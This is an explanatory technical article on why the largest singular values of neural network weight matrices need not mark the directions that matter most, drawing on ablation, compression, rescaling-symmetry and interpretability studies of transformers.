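# Why large singular values need not mark functionally important directions in neural network weights

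## What a singular value measures, and why it is taken for importance

A neural network consists largely of weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers adjusted during training. Each matrix turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method from linear algebra, writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms and ranks them by size. Engineers compress networks by discarding the smallest terms, and interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, often look at the largest terms first. Both practices are based on the assumption that larger terms matter more to the network's behaviour. This is often true, but the SVD uses only the numbers in one matrix, while behaviour also depends on the vectors that reach that matrix and on what later layers do with its output.

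Take a matrix W that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The SVD writes it as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term contains an input direction vᵢ (the right singular vector), an output direction uᵢ (the left singular vector) and a non-negative number σᵢ, the singular value. All the directions have length one. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. By convention σ₁ is the largest. Each term multiplies the amount of x that lies along vᵢ by σᵢ and outputs that much of uᵢ. An input of length one along vᵢ therefore comes out with length σᵢ, so the singular value is a gain. The rank of the matrix, r, is the number of terms with a singular value above zero.

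Suppose W has the rows (6, 8) and (0.8, −0.6). It maps the input (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0), which gives σ₁ = 10, and the input (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 1), which gives σ₂ = 1. Most inputs lie partly along both directions. The input (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along the top direction and 0.8 along the bottom one, and W maps it to (6, 0.8).

The order of the terms is less reliable when singular values are close together. If two are equal, rotating the pair of directions gives an equally valid decomposition. If they are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights mixes the two directions.

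### The matrices of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In the attention part, the query and key matrices together determine which other tokens a token draws on, the value matrix computes what to take from them, and the output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices. In the feed-forward part, an up-projection matrix produces a wider vector, a nonlinear function acts on it, and a down-projection matrix brings it back to the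 original width. Some models add a gate matrix, whose output multiplies that of the up-projection.

Normalization keeps the vectors at a workable scale. It divides each vector by a measure of its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The LayerNorm variant also subtracts the mean. After the last layer and a final normalization, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into next-token probabilities.

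### Causal importance

The causal importance of a direction is how much a stated behaviour, or the model's loss (its average prediction error), changes when someone removes or alters that direction. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, points to an early version of this idea from 1990, when Yann LeCun and colleagues defined a parameter's importance as the increase in training error after it is deleted. They found that deleting the parameters ranked lowest by this measure damaged a network less than deleting those with the smallest magnitudes.

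Ablation means removing a component to measure its effect. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) used the simplest kind. They set one or more singular values to zero, multiplied the matrix back together and ran the model again. Xu instead replaces a vector's component along the chosen directions with its average over many documents, which keeps whatever is constant there and removes only what varies between inputs. Zeroing also removes the constant part, which can do damage if later layers rely on it. Results also depend on whether one reports the total effect of an ablation or its effect relative to the size of the change, because deleting a large term is a large change.

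Importance in this sense is always importance for a particular behaviour. In the small example above, suppose a later step computes the answer to one question from the sign of the first output coordinate and the answer to another from the sign of the second. Deleting the term of size 10 ruins only the first answer, and deleting the term of size 1 ruins only the second.

Real models show similar splits. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) zeroed 7,013 of the smaller singular values in the value matrices of the language model LLaMA-3-8B. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, fell from 66.0% to 25.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 81.2% to 77.9%. Testing only on PIQA would have made those directions look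 nearly dispensable. They drew the singular values at random from those below a cutoff and did not survey how much the result varies with the draw.

### What the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees

Measuring causal importance takes at least one more run of the model for every candidate direction. An SVD takes one computation per matrix and no data, so ranking directions by singular value would be very convenient if the ranking matched their causal importance.

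The best-known justification for treating singular values as a measure of importance is a theorem that Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936. They proved that no matrix of rank k is closer to W than the sum of W's k largest SVD terms, where distance is measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. The error of this approximation is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. In the example, keeping only the large term leaves a squared error of 1, while keeping only the small term leaves 100.

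The result also limits how much the layer's output can change. For any input x, the output of the shortened matrix differs from Wx by at most the largest dropped singular value times the length of x. If the dropped singular values are all zero, the output does not change, so the dropped directions are unimportant.

When the approximation error is above zero, the theorem bounds the error in the matrix but not the resulting error in behaviour. It weights every output direction equally, whereas a later layer may respond strongly to one and ignore another. Dropping the small term in the example removes only about 1% of the matrix's total squared size, but all of the information needed for the second answer.

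### Outliers as a sign of learning

Random-matrix theory gives another reason for trusting size. Networks usually start training with random weights, so a matrix of pure noise is a natural baseline. For a large matrix with independent random entries, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the distribution of singular values. They fill a band with sharp edges that depend only on the shape of the matrix and the variance of its entries. With N rows, M columns (N ≥ M) and variance s², the squared singular values divided by N run from s²(1 − √(M/N))² to s²(1 + √(M/N))². Researchers call the singular values inside the band the bulk and those above it outliers.

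*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) models a trained weight matrix as noise plus a learned signal, and treats the outlying singular values as the visible part of that signal. In one 512-by-512 layer of a small image classifier, training left the bulk of the singular values about as wide as before and pushed several beyond it. The upper end of the squared singular values rose from about 3.2 to about 7.2 in the paper's units, although the sum of the squared singular values hardly changed. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), a later theoretical analysis, describes how weight updates accumulate until their combined signal is strong enough to move a singular value out of the bulk.

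Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, also examined the singular vectors. In a random matrix, the entries of a singular vector follow a bell curve. In networks trained to classify images, only the vectors with the largest singular values departed clearly from that pattern. The three then proposed, in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022), cleaning up weight matrices by deleting the small and intermediate singular values. In later work on transformers, however, they found departures from the Marchenko–Pastur band among the smallest singular values too.

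An outlier is good evidence that training has put structure into a matrix, but the absence of outliers is only weak evidence that the matrix has no learned structure. Martin and Mahoney warn that a matrix can fit the Marchenko–Pastur law and still contain a signal too weak to show in the spectrum. Consider a 512-by-512 matrix whose noise has variance one. By their formula, a signal with a single input direction and a single output direction produces an outlier only if its size exceeds about 22.6. The noise alone has singular values up to about 45, so a learned term can be almost half as large as the largest noise term and leave no outlier. Thamm and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a network that has learned to copy a random network perfectly has weights that look like noise. Outliers can also be hard to separate from the bulk. In most of the larger networks that Martin and Mahoney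 examined, the spectrum had a long, heavy tail with no clean gap between the two, so there was no obvious cutoff.

Training may also produce structure that is of no use. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes large outliers that remain even after a layer's weights are randomized, and links them to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples at the expense of performance on new ones.

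Conversely, a network can depend on directions that training barely changed. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier so that its weights stayed close to their random starting values. It reached 44% accuracy, against 53% for the same network with ordinary training. Deleting the smallest 20% of singular values in the hidden layers significantly reduced its accuracy but had a negligible effect on the ordinary network. They also froze the first two layers of a network at random values and trained only the rest. Zeroing singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers reduced this network's accuracy to chance, while a fully trained network kept 50% accuracy. The later layers had apparently learned to use fine detail in the output of the random ones.

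The strongest evidence that outliers are important comes from ablation. When Dewage and colleagues zeroed every singular value above the Marchenko–Pastur cutoff in the attention matrices of Mistral-7B, MMLU accuracy fell from 62.7% to 26.9% and PIQA accuracy from 82.3% to 50.8%, both close to chance. Deleting many bulk singular values from two LLaMA models did much less harm. In LLaMA-1-7B, accuracy fell by 0.2 points on PIQA and 6.0 on MMLU.

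This is evidence that large singular values matter in total, but it tests the ranking only coarsely. The cutoff labelled about a third of the singular values in Mistral's attention matrices as outliers, so the experiment removed most of the squared size of the query, key and output matrices at once. The comparison is also between different models. The experiment doesn't show whether the 10th direction matters more than the 500th, or how much damage removing each one does relative to its singular value.

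### Reading meaning from singular vectors

Interpretability research gives a more informal reason. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black compared the singular vectors of transformer weights with the vectors that represent individual tokens. They listed the closest matches for each singular vector, and many of the lists had an obvious theme. *Traveling Words* (2023) extended the method to the input side of attention heads. In one head, most of the singular vectors related to jobs or industries, but the heads in the first layer showed no pattern.

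This makes it easy to treat the top singular vectors as the main content of a matrix. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the SVD to attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It correctly describes a singular value as how strongly a head maps an input direction to an output direction, and then presents the singular vectors as a way to find the "most significant features" that the head can extract. The weights show what a head would do with an input along a given direction, but not how often such inputs arrive or whether anything later in the model uses the result.

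The top direction isn't always the most informative either. In a comment on Millidge and Black's work, Davis Brown reported that the top singular direction in the image models his team studied was systematically less interpretable than the others. In one classifier it tended to encode something like fur or hair texture, which many classes share.

### An older warning from statistics

Statisticians met a similar problem decades earlier. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most, called principal components. Analysts often replace the original variables with these components before fitting a regression, and by the 1970s some textbooks recommended keeping the components with large variance and dropping the rest. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, objected that a component with very little variance can be the one that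 predicts the outcome.

His clearest example is predicting the height of the cloud base at an airport. Two of the measurements are the surface temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water. They tend to rise and fall together, so their sum varies much more than their difference. But the difference measures humidity, which affects cloud height. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, the last component was approximately this difference. It accounted for 0.4% of the total variation but was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

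Jolliffe found three more cases in the published literature. In one, a study of the date of monsoon onset, the three most useful of ten components were the eighth, second and tenth by variance. In another, a chemical engineering problem, a component with 0.06% of the variance belonged in the regression. He also acknowledged that in the two then best-known examples, as first analysed, only the high-variance components had mattered. He objected to ranking components without regard to the outcome, and he suspected that doing so failed fairly often.

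The parallel with weight matrices is imperfect, because Jolliffe's components rank directions by how much the data vary along them, while singular values rank directions by how much a matrix amplifies them. But neither ranking depends on the outcome. Xu draws this parallel explicitly for language models, where the choice between two likely next tokens can depend on a small difference between their logits.

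### Ranking within a matrix and comparing between matrices

The claim that large singular values matter can mean two things, which need separate evidence. It can mean that, within one matrix, removing a direction with σ = 10 does more damage than removing one with σ = 1, where both act on the same input vectors and write to the same place. It can also mean that larger values matter more across different matrices, for example that a direction with σ = 10 in a query matrix matters more than one with σ = 1 in a feed-forward matrix several layers later.

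Rescaling can change a matrix's singular values without changing what the network does. In a standard attention head without bias terms, the query and key matrices affect the result only through the product of their outputs. Multiplying every entry of the query matrix by 10 and dividing every entry of the key matrix by 10 therefore leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The order of the singular values within each matrix stays the same, but the ratio between the two matrices' singular values changes by a factor of 100, so that ratio cannot show which matrix matters more.

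Measuring each singular value against its own matrix's noise band removes this arbitrary scale but does not make matrices comparable. When Dewage and colleagues removed 47,676 bulk singular values from the attention-output matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, the model's MMLU score fell by 5.4 points. When they removed 7,013 from the value matrices, the score fell by 40.6 points. Four query heads share each value head in this model, and Dewage and colleagues suggest that this sharing spreads what the value matrices have learned over many singular values, so that few stand out from the bulk.

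## How inputs and later layers change what a direction is worth

The damage from deleting one SVD term depends on its singular value, how much of the layer's input lies along its input direction, and how strongly the loss responds to a change along its output direction. A short calculation shows how these three factors combine and when ranking by singular value alone gives the right order.

### The effect of deleting one term

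Suppose a layer computes h = Wx and someone deletes the i-th term of W. The output changes by

δh = −σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ

where vᵢ·x is the amount of the input that lies along vᵢ. If an input has no component along vᵢ, its output stays the same, however large σᵢ is.

The next step is from the output to the loss. For a small change in h, the loss changes by approximately g·δh + ½δhᵀHδh. Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to h, and H is its curvature, the matrix of second derivatives. Averaged over the training data, the slope part equals −σᵢ times the derivative of the loss with respect to σᵢ. At an optimum this derivative is zero, because otherwise a small adjustment of σᵢ would lower the loss. Only the curvature part remains:

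ΔL ≈ ½σᵢ² E[(vᵢ·x)² uᵢᵀHuᵢ]

E is the average over inputs. The formula multiplies the squared singular value, the input variation (vᵢ·x)², and the downstream sensitivity uᵢᵀHuᵢ, which is how sharply the loss curves when the output moves along uᵢ.

If the input variation and the downstream sensitivity are independent, we can multiply their averages. If a direction has σ = 10, an input variance of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.1, and the inputs average zero along it, deleting it raises the loss by about ½ × 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.05. Deleting another direction with σ = 0.5, a variance of 4 and a curvature of 5 raises the loss by ½ × 0.25 × 4 × 5 = 2.5, or 50 times as much, although its singular value is 20 times smaller. The 400-fold difference in squared singular values cancels the 400-fold difference in variances, so the difference in loss comes from the 50-fold difference in curvature.

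Ranking directions by singular value is correct if input variation and downstream sensitivity are the same for every direction in the matrix. The ranking can also hold when these two factors vary considerably, because the singular value is squared. A direction whose singular value is ten times another's ranks below it only if the product of its input variation and downstream sensitivity is more than 100 times smaller. This helps explain why large singular values often matter. But differences that large can occur, and a direction with a small singular value can have high downstream sensitivity, as Xu found for the smallest singular values of the unembedding matrix.

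The formula depends on several approximations. Deleting a top term may be too large a change for a quadratic to describe. The formula assumes a slope of zero, but language models rarely reach an exact optimum, and even there the slope is zero for the training loss but need not be for a particular behaviour, such as accuracy in arithmetic. The formula also treats the strength of a direction's signal and later layers' sensitivity to it as independent. If a direction carried a signal only in computer code, and later layers responded to it only there, multiplying the averages would understate the damage. In a transformer, the deletion changes the output at every token, and these changes can interact.

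The effect of deleting one direction can also depend on which others are deleted. *SVD-Surgeon* (Safari and Hutter, 2026) treats the singular values as the parameters and writes the change in loss as ½δσᵀH̄δσ, where δσ is the change in the singular values and H̄ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of them. The diagonal entries of H̄ determine the increase in loss from deleting each term alone. The off-diagonal entries make the increase from deleting two terms larger or smaller than the sum of the separate increases. If the remaining singular values are adjusted to compensate, the increase from deleting the i-th term falls to σᵢ²/(2[H̄⁻¹]ᵢᵢ). When H̄ is close to the identity matrix, the increase is about σᵢ²/2 with or without this adjustment, which ranks the terms by the size of their singular values.

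### Correcting for the inputs

Engineers who compress language models have tested the input factor on a large scale. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses whitening, a change of coordinates that gives a layer's inputs the same average size along every direction. The method runs 256 text samples through the model, collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and computes a matrix S for which SSᵀ = XXᵀ. It then takes the SVD of WS instead of W, drops the smallest terms, and multiplies by S⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates.

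After whitening, the input factor is the same for every direction. Wang and colleagues prove that dropping one term then causes a total error in the layer's output equal to that term's new singular value. Dropping several terms causes an error equal to the square root of the sum of their squared singular values. This is the Eckart–Young result applied to the layer's outputs on real text instead of the entries of its weight matrix.

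If the two directions in the numerical example belong to the same matrix and their inputs are uncorrelated, whitening multiplies each singular value by the standard deviation of its input, so 10 becomes 10 × 0.1 = 1 and 0.5 becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1. The two values are now equal, so the directions differ only in their downstream sensitivity. In real matrices the inputs are correlated, so whitening changes the singular directions as well as their order.

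The main comparison used LLaMA models compressed by 20%. Storing an SVD term takes one number for every row and one for every column, so a 20% saving on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix means keeping only 1,638 of the 4,096 terms. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The uncompressed 7B model has a perplexity of 5.68.

| Model | Plain truncation | Truncation after whitening |
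|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-7B | 20,061 | 7.94 |
| LLaMA-13B | 946 | 6.61 |
| LLaMA-30B | 54.1 | 5.63 |
| LLaMA-65B | 11.3 | 6.58 |

Keeping only the largest singular values ruined the 7B model, while keeping the same number of terms after whitening left it usable. Both methods choose terms by size, so the difference comes from whitening, which takes the inputs into account. The gap was much smaller in larger models. At 65B, plain truncation was still worse but did not make the model collapse, so the 7B result doesn't show how badly the ranking fails in general.

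The whitening samples also came from WikiText-2, which gives the method an advantage on that test. On C4, a collection of web text, the whitened 7B model had a perplexity of 15.84, compared with 7.34 for the original and 18,800 for plain truncation. When Wang and colleagues took the samples from C4 instead, perplexity on C4 improved to 13.77 and perplexity on WikiText-2 worsened from 7.94 to 8.62. The best ranking of directions therefore depends somewhat on the text, as expected if the inputs matter.

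ASVD, an earlier and much cruder correction, achieved most of the improvement. It rescales each input coordinate by its average absolute value and ignores correlations between coordinates. It gave the 7B model a perplexity of 11.14, whereas Fisher-weighted SVD, which weights by the loss's sensitivity instead of by the inputs, gave 1,727. Plain truncation thus seems to fail largely because some input coordinates are much larger than others. But ASVD's singular values don't always rank directions by how much output error dropping them causes. In a small example by Wang and colleagues, dropping the smallest singular value, 0.1, causes an error of 1.1, while dropping the next smallest, 0.9, causes an error of 0.7.

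### Adding the response of later layers

Whitening minimizes the error in a layer's output, but even a small error can be harmful if later layers are sensitive to it. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) makes this objection and estimates how each whitened singular value affects the loss before choosing which to drop.

Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GA-SVD*, correct for both sides. They approximate the loss from replacing W by a compressed matrix as ½Tr(Σₛ ΔW Σₓ ΔWᵀ), where ΔW is the error in the weights and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σₓ describes how the inputs vary, and Σₛ is the average product of the loss's output gradients with themselves, which they use as an estimate of curvature. For a single deleted term, the expression becomes

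½σᵢ²(vᵢᵀΣₓvᵢ)(uᵢᵀΣₛuᵢ)

This is the earlier formula with the input and output factors treated as independent. To measure the gradients, Tang and colleagues generate text with a compressed model and compare its next-token probabilities with the original model's.

This step added a modest gain when Tang and colleagues compressed Mistral-7B by 20%. The compressed model solved 20.7% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval with the step and 19.1% without it, a difference of fewer than three problems. Its score rose from 32.0% to 34.1% on MBPP, another programming test, and from 18.1% to 18.5% on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The step also changes the text used to compute the input statistics, so these gains may not be due to downstream sensitivity alone.

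The number of directions kept in each matrix made more difference on the programming tests. Without a search for the best allocation across matrices, the HumanEval score fell to 16.7% and the MBPP score to 30.9%. The ranks found by the search differed widely between layers and types of matrix. For comparisons between matrices, then, a uniform rule based on rank did worse than measuring the effect on the whole model.

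Safari and Hutter more directly tested how well whitening ranks the terms. They removed 60% of the parameters of OPT-6.7B, a language model with an original perplexity of 10.9. Whitened truncation gave a perplexity of 53.2, and adjusting the remaining singular values lowered it to 23.8. Choosing terms by estimated damage to the loss, instead of by whitened singular value, lowered it only slightly further, to 23.4. Once the inputs are taken into account, the size of a singular value seems to be a fairly good guide to which terms to drop. However, the damage estimates may have been too rough to improve on it, since Safari and Hutter estimated the curvature from a sample of gradients, ignored interactions between layers, and left part of the smallest terms out of the calculation.

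### Scalings that leave the function unchanged

Some differences in singular values have no effect on the network's behaviour. For example, some feed-forward layers use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In such a layer, multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number c also multiplies its activation by c. Dividing its output weights by c cancels the change.

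Suppose two neurons have the input matrix diag(3, 1), with singular values 3 and 1. The first neuron receives 3 times the first input coordinate, and the second receives the second coordinate unchanged. If we multiply the first neuron's input weights by 1/6 and its output weights by 6, the input matrix becomes diag(0.5, 1). The first direction now has the smaller singular value, but the network computes the same function. In the formula for the loss, the first direction's σ² falls by a factor of 36 and its downstream sensitivity rises by a factor of 36, so deleting the direction does the same damage in both versions.

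Multiplying a whole query matrix by 10 doesn't change the order of its singular values, but rescaling single neurons can change the order in their weight matrix. If the neurons' input weight vectors are not at right angles to each other, rescaling also changes the singular vectors, so deleting "the top direction" may remove a different direction before and after rescaling.

This rescaling is exact for ReLU but not for GELU, the smooth function in GPT-2's feed-forward layers, because doubling GELU's input does not exactly double its output. For models with a gate matrix, Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that one can rescale each channel of the up-projection and undo this exactly in the down-projection, as long as the gate stays fixed.

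Attention allows more than rescaling, because a head only takes a weighted average between its value and output matrices and applies no nonlinear function there. With vectors written as rows, a head multiplies its input by W_V and then by W_O. Replacing W_V by W_V G and W_O by G⁻¹W_O, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the product W_V W_O unchanged. If the SVD of a head's value matrix is W_V = UΣVᵀ and all its singular values are above zero, choosing G = VΣ⁻¹ turns the value matrix into U, whose singular values all equal 1, and moves the differences in size into the output matrix. The number of outliers in a value matrix, which Dewage and colleagues used to decide what to remove, therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent versions training produced.

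*GaugeQuant* (2026) restricts G to rotations, which change the singular vectors of the value matrix but not its singular values. Query heads that share a value head must also share G.

In the simplest case, the query and key matrices allow the same freedom, with W_Q W_Kᵀ as the product that stays fixed. Many recent models, however, use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys within separate two-dimensional planes, by angles that depend on the token's position. A general G would interfere with these rotations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that RoPE allows only a smaller set of changes to the query and key matrices, while the value–output freedom remains complete. The remaining query–key changes amount to a rotation and a rescaling within each plane. Since different planes can have different scales, the order of the singular values within a head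 is still partly arbitrary.

RoPE also complicates the choice of which matrix to decompose. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that attention then depends on a separate query–key product for each distance between tokens. No single SVD therefore describes the head at all distances.

Query–key normalization, which some models add, restricts the choice in a different way. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes a common form, in which the model divides each head's query and key separately by their root mean squares. Multiplying a head's query matrix by 10 then has almost no effect, even without a matching change to the keys, but stretching some query coordinates more than others changes the result. The order of the singular values within one head is therefore no longer arbitrary, although rescaling whole heads can still change how their singular values rank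 against each other in the full query matrix. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) adds that normalization removes much of the information in a query's length, which otherwise controls how sharply the head focuses on a few tokens.

| Weights | Changes that preserve the function | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output weights of a ReLU neuron | Factors c and 1/c, with c positive | Product of the neuron's output and input weights |
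| Value and output matrices | Any invertible G for each value head | W_V W_O for each head |
| Query and key matrices, no RoPE or normalization | Any invertible G for each head | W_Q W_Kᵀ for each head |
| Query and key matrices with RoPE | Rotation and rescaling within each plane | The query–key product at every distance |
| Query and key matrices with normalization | Overall scale of each head's queries and of its keys | The normalized queries and keys |

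Extreme scalings seem to be rare in practice. Kim examined eight public models and found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the overall sizes of their paired matrices. Training evidently favors some equivalent versions over others, partly because of weight decay. But balance in overall size does not determine the finer choices that a matrix G allows. Some compression methods also rescale weights deliberately, so a model's scales may reflect earlier processing.

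Kim's experiments show how much harm a scale-dependent ranking can do. Kim ranked attention heads by the size of their gradients, not by singular values, but gradients depend on the same arbitrary scales. Kim rescaled the heads of a language model trained to classify film reviews, without changing its predictions, and then used the ranking to prune 22 heads from each version. The two selections differed in only four heads, but one pruned model kept an accuracy of 94.84% while the other fell to 50.92%, about chance.

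### Learning which directions a task uses

Taking the SVD of W_V W_O or W_Q W_Kᵀ avoids the arbitrary choice of G, but inputs and later layers can still make a direction with a smaller singular value matter more than one with a larger value. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed these products and the two matrices of each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small. They learned which directions a task requires instead of choosing them by singular value.

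They gave every singular direction a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its singular value. With the model's weights fixed, they trained the masks to keep the next-token probabilities close to the original model's while keeping the sum of the masks small. They measured closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The sum counts every mask equally, whatever the direction's singular value, so a mask should stay high only if its direction helps to reproduce the model's behaviour.

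Except in the query–key products, the method replaces what a mask removes with the signal from a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer. If a direction carries the same signal in both prompts, removing it has no effect. The masks therefore measure which directions carry the difference between answers, and a direction that carries a large constant signal can receive a mask of zero.

Their main test was indirect-object identification. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". About 9% of the directions kept a mask above 0.01. Using only these directions, the model had a KL divergence of 0.21 from the original and an accuracy of 70%, against 79% for the full model. The exact-match score, apparently the share of prompts on which the two models make the same prediction, was 0.77. On a task that requires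 choosing "he" or "she", about 3% of the directions gave an exact match of 0.86. On a task that requires completing a year so that it is later than a given year, about 5% gave only 0.33, though many completions are correct there.

Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned selection had a substantially lower KL divergence than either the largest directions or a random choice, but the appendix they cite for details gives no figures for either baseline. The result supports the view that size is not the best guide to what a task requires, but without those figures readers can't tell how much worse it is. The learned selection was also likely to have some advantage because its masks were trained on the task, while the ranking by size was not.

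Within a single matrix, a direction with a smaller singular value can have a higher mask. In the query–key product of head 6 in layer 9, the masks for the indirect-object task were 0.53 for the largest direction, 0.64 for the 7th and 0.97 for the 28th. The largest direction responds mainly to the first token of any text, while the 28th responds to names. In head 9 of layer 6, the masks for the task with years were 1.00 for the 2nd direction, almost zero for the 7th and 0.99 for the 20th. Ahmad and colleagues chose which directions to discuss, so these examples show that mask values can depart from the order of the singular values, but not how often they do.

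A low mask doesn't prove that a direction is inactive, either. In another head, the 26th direction gave its highest attention score to the relevant year in 90.9% of the prompts, yet its mask was close to zero. The 3rd and 31st directions scored the relevant year highest even more often and kept masks of 1.00, so the 26th may have been redundant.

The clearest case of a large singular value with little importance comes from the pronoun task. The top direction in the value–output product of head 7 in layer 11 has a singular value of 22.07, but its mask was 0.000013. Its output raises the scores of words such as "herself", "her" and "she", so from the weights alone it looks like the model's main direction for feminine pronouns. But the average input along it was 0.755 in prompts that call for "he" and 0.774 in prompts that call for "she", so it raises the scores of feminine words by almost the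 same amount in both.

The top direction in head 9 of layer 10 has a smaller singular value, 9.15, and favours similar words, but its average input changes from −0.273 to 0.652. Multiplying that change by the singular value gives an output difference of about 8.5, compared with 0.4 for the direction with the larger singular value. The head 9 direction had a mask of 1.00. The two directions come from different matrices, but both matrices are value–output products, so a different choice of G could not reverse the comparison.

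The difference in output does not explain every mask. One direction in layer 6, which favours "they" and "them", also has a difference of only about 0.4 but kept a mask of 1.00. It acts earlier in the network, so later layers may amplify its signal. Unlike the simple multiplication, the masks account for this kind of downstream sensitivity.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether the directions with high masks cause the choice of pronoun. The gender directions they list have singular values from 6.5 to 9.2. They replaced the input along each selected direction with its average from prompts of the other gender. In prompts that call for "he", the correct pronoun's average logit lead fell from +2.53 to −1.10, and 83.5% of the "he" predictions became "she". In prompts that call for "she", the lead fell from +2.84 to +1.01, and 4.7% of the predictions changed. Doubling the strength of the intervention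 changed 67% of these predictions, and multiplying it by five changed all of them, but such strong interventions may push the model outside its normal range. The same replacement along the direction with a singular value of 22.07 would change its average input by only 0.019.

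## What normalization does to the scale of a direction

A transformer normalizes the residual stream before almost every matrix that takes it as input. The effect of a singular direction therefore depends on both its singular value and the size of the whole residual vector. A direction that the next matrix maps almost to zero can still change the output by changing that size.

The two common forms of normalization are

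LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/√(s² + ε) + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/√(m + ε)

Here μ and s² are the mean and variance of the coordinates of x, and m is the mean of the squared coordinates. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, ⊙ is coordinate-wise multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a gain of 1 and no bias, LayerNorm turns both (1, 3, 5, 7) and (10, 30, 50, 70) into (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34).

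Most of layer normalization is linear. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that one can merge the gain, the bias and the subtraction of the mean into neighbouring matrices. The division has to stay, because the divisor is different for each input.

Adding the same number to every coordinate of x does not change LayerNorm's output, because μ rises by that number and x − μ and s² stay the same. In a model such as GPT-2, where every layer reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, an SVD term whose output direction has equal entries in all coordinates therefore has no effect, even if its singular value is the largest in the matrix. For this reason, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) removes this component from the weights before analysing them. It also removes any part of the unembedding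 that raises all logits equally, because such a shift does not change the softmax output. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so the equal-entries direction can matter in models that use it.

### Rescaling a whole matrix

If a model normalizes the output Wx immediately, replacing W by cW for any positive c changes almost nothing, because the division cancels c except for a small effect from the constant ε in the denominator. A matrix with singular values 10 and 1 can therefore give almost the same normalized output as one with singular values 1,000 and 100. Comparing the sizes of singular values between such matrices is meaningless, although rescaling preserves their ranking within each matrix. The training loss is also the same at each scale, so weight decay and the optimizer determine the scale that W reaches in training.

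Query–key normalization works this way within each head. So does Peri-Norm, which *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes as normalizing the output of each block again. In the more common pre-norm design, a layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the next layer normalizes the sum. Multiplying one matrix by 10 therefore increases its share of the sum and changes the result. To keep the result the same, one would have to rescale everything that enters the stream by the same factor, including the token embeddings and every layer's output.

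Even where the ranking is unchanged, normalization makes the terms of a matrix interact, so the damage from deleting a large term can come partly from how normalization rescales the others. The first example in this reference mapped the input (1, 0) to (6, 0.8), where the two coordinates come from the terms with singular values 10 and 1. Dividing by the length gives (0.99, 0.13). Deleting the smaller term changes this only slightly, to (1, 0). Deleting the larger term leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after the division, making the remaining signal more than seven times as strong as it was before the deletion.

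### Folding in the gain

The gain γ scales each input to the matrix W that follows it, which is equivalent to scaling the corresponding column of W. If z is the normalized vector before the gain, then W(γ ⊙ z) = (W diag(γ))z, where diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix of gains. Researchers call replacing W with W diag(γ) "folding in" the gain.

Suppose W = diag(4, 1) and the normalization gains are 0.2 and 1. The larger singular value of W, 4, belongs to the first coordinate. Folding the gains into W doesn't change what the network computes, but it gives diag(0.8, 1), whose larger singular value, 1, belongs to the second coordinate.

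Unequal gains can also rotate the singular directions. The matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0.8, −0.6) has singular values 10 and 1 and top input direction (0.6, 0.8). Folding in gains of 0.1 and 1 changes the singular values to 8.04 and 0.12 and the top input direction to (0.07, 1.00), about 33 degrees away. Deleting the top direction before folding therefore tests a different direction than deleting it after folding.

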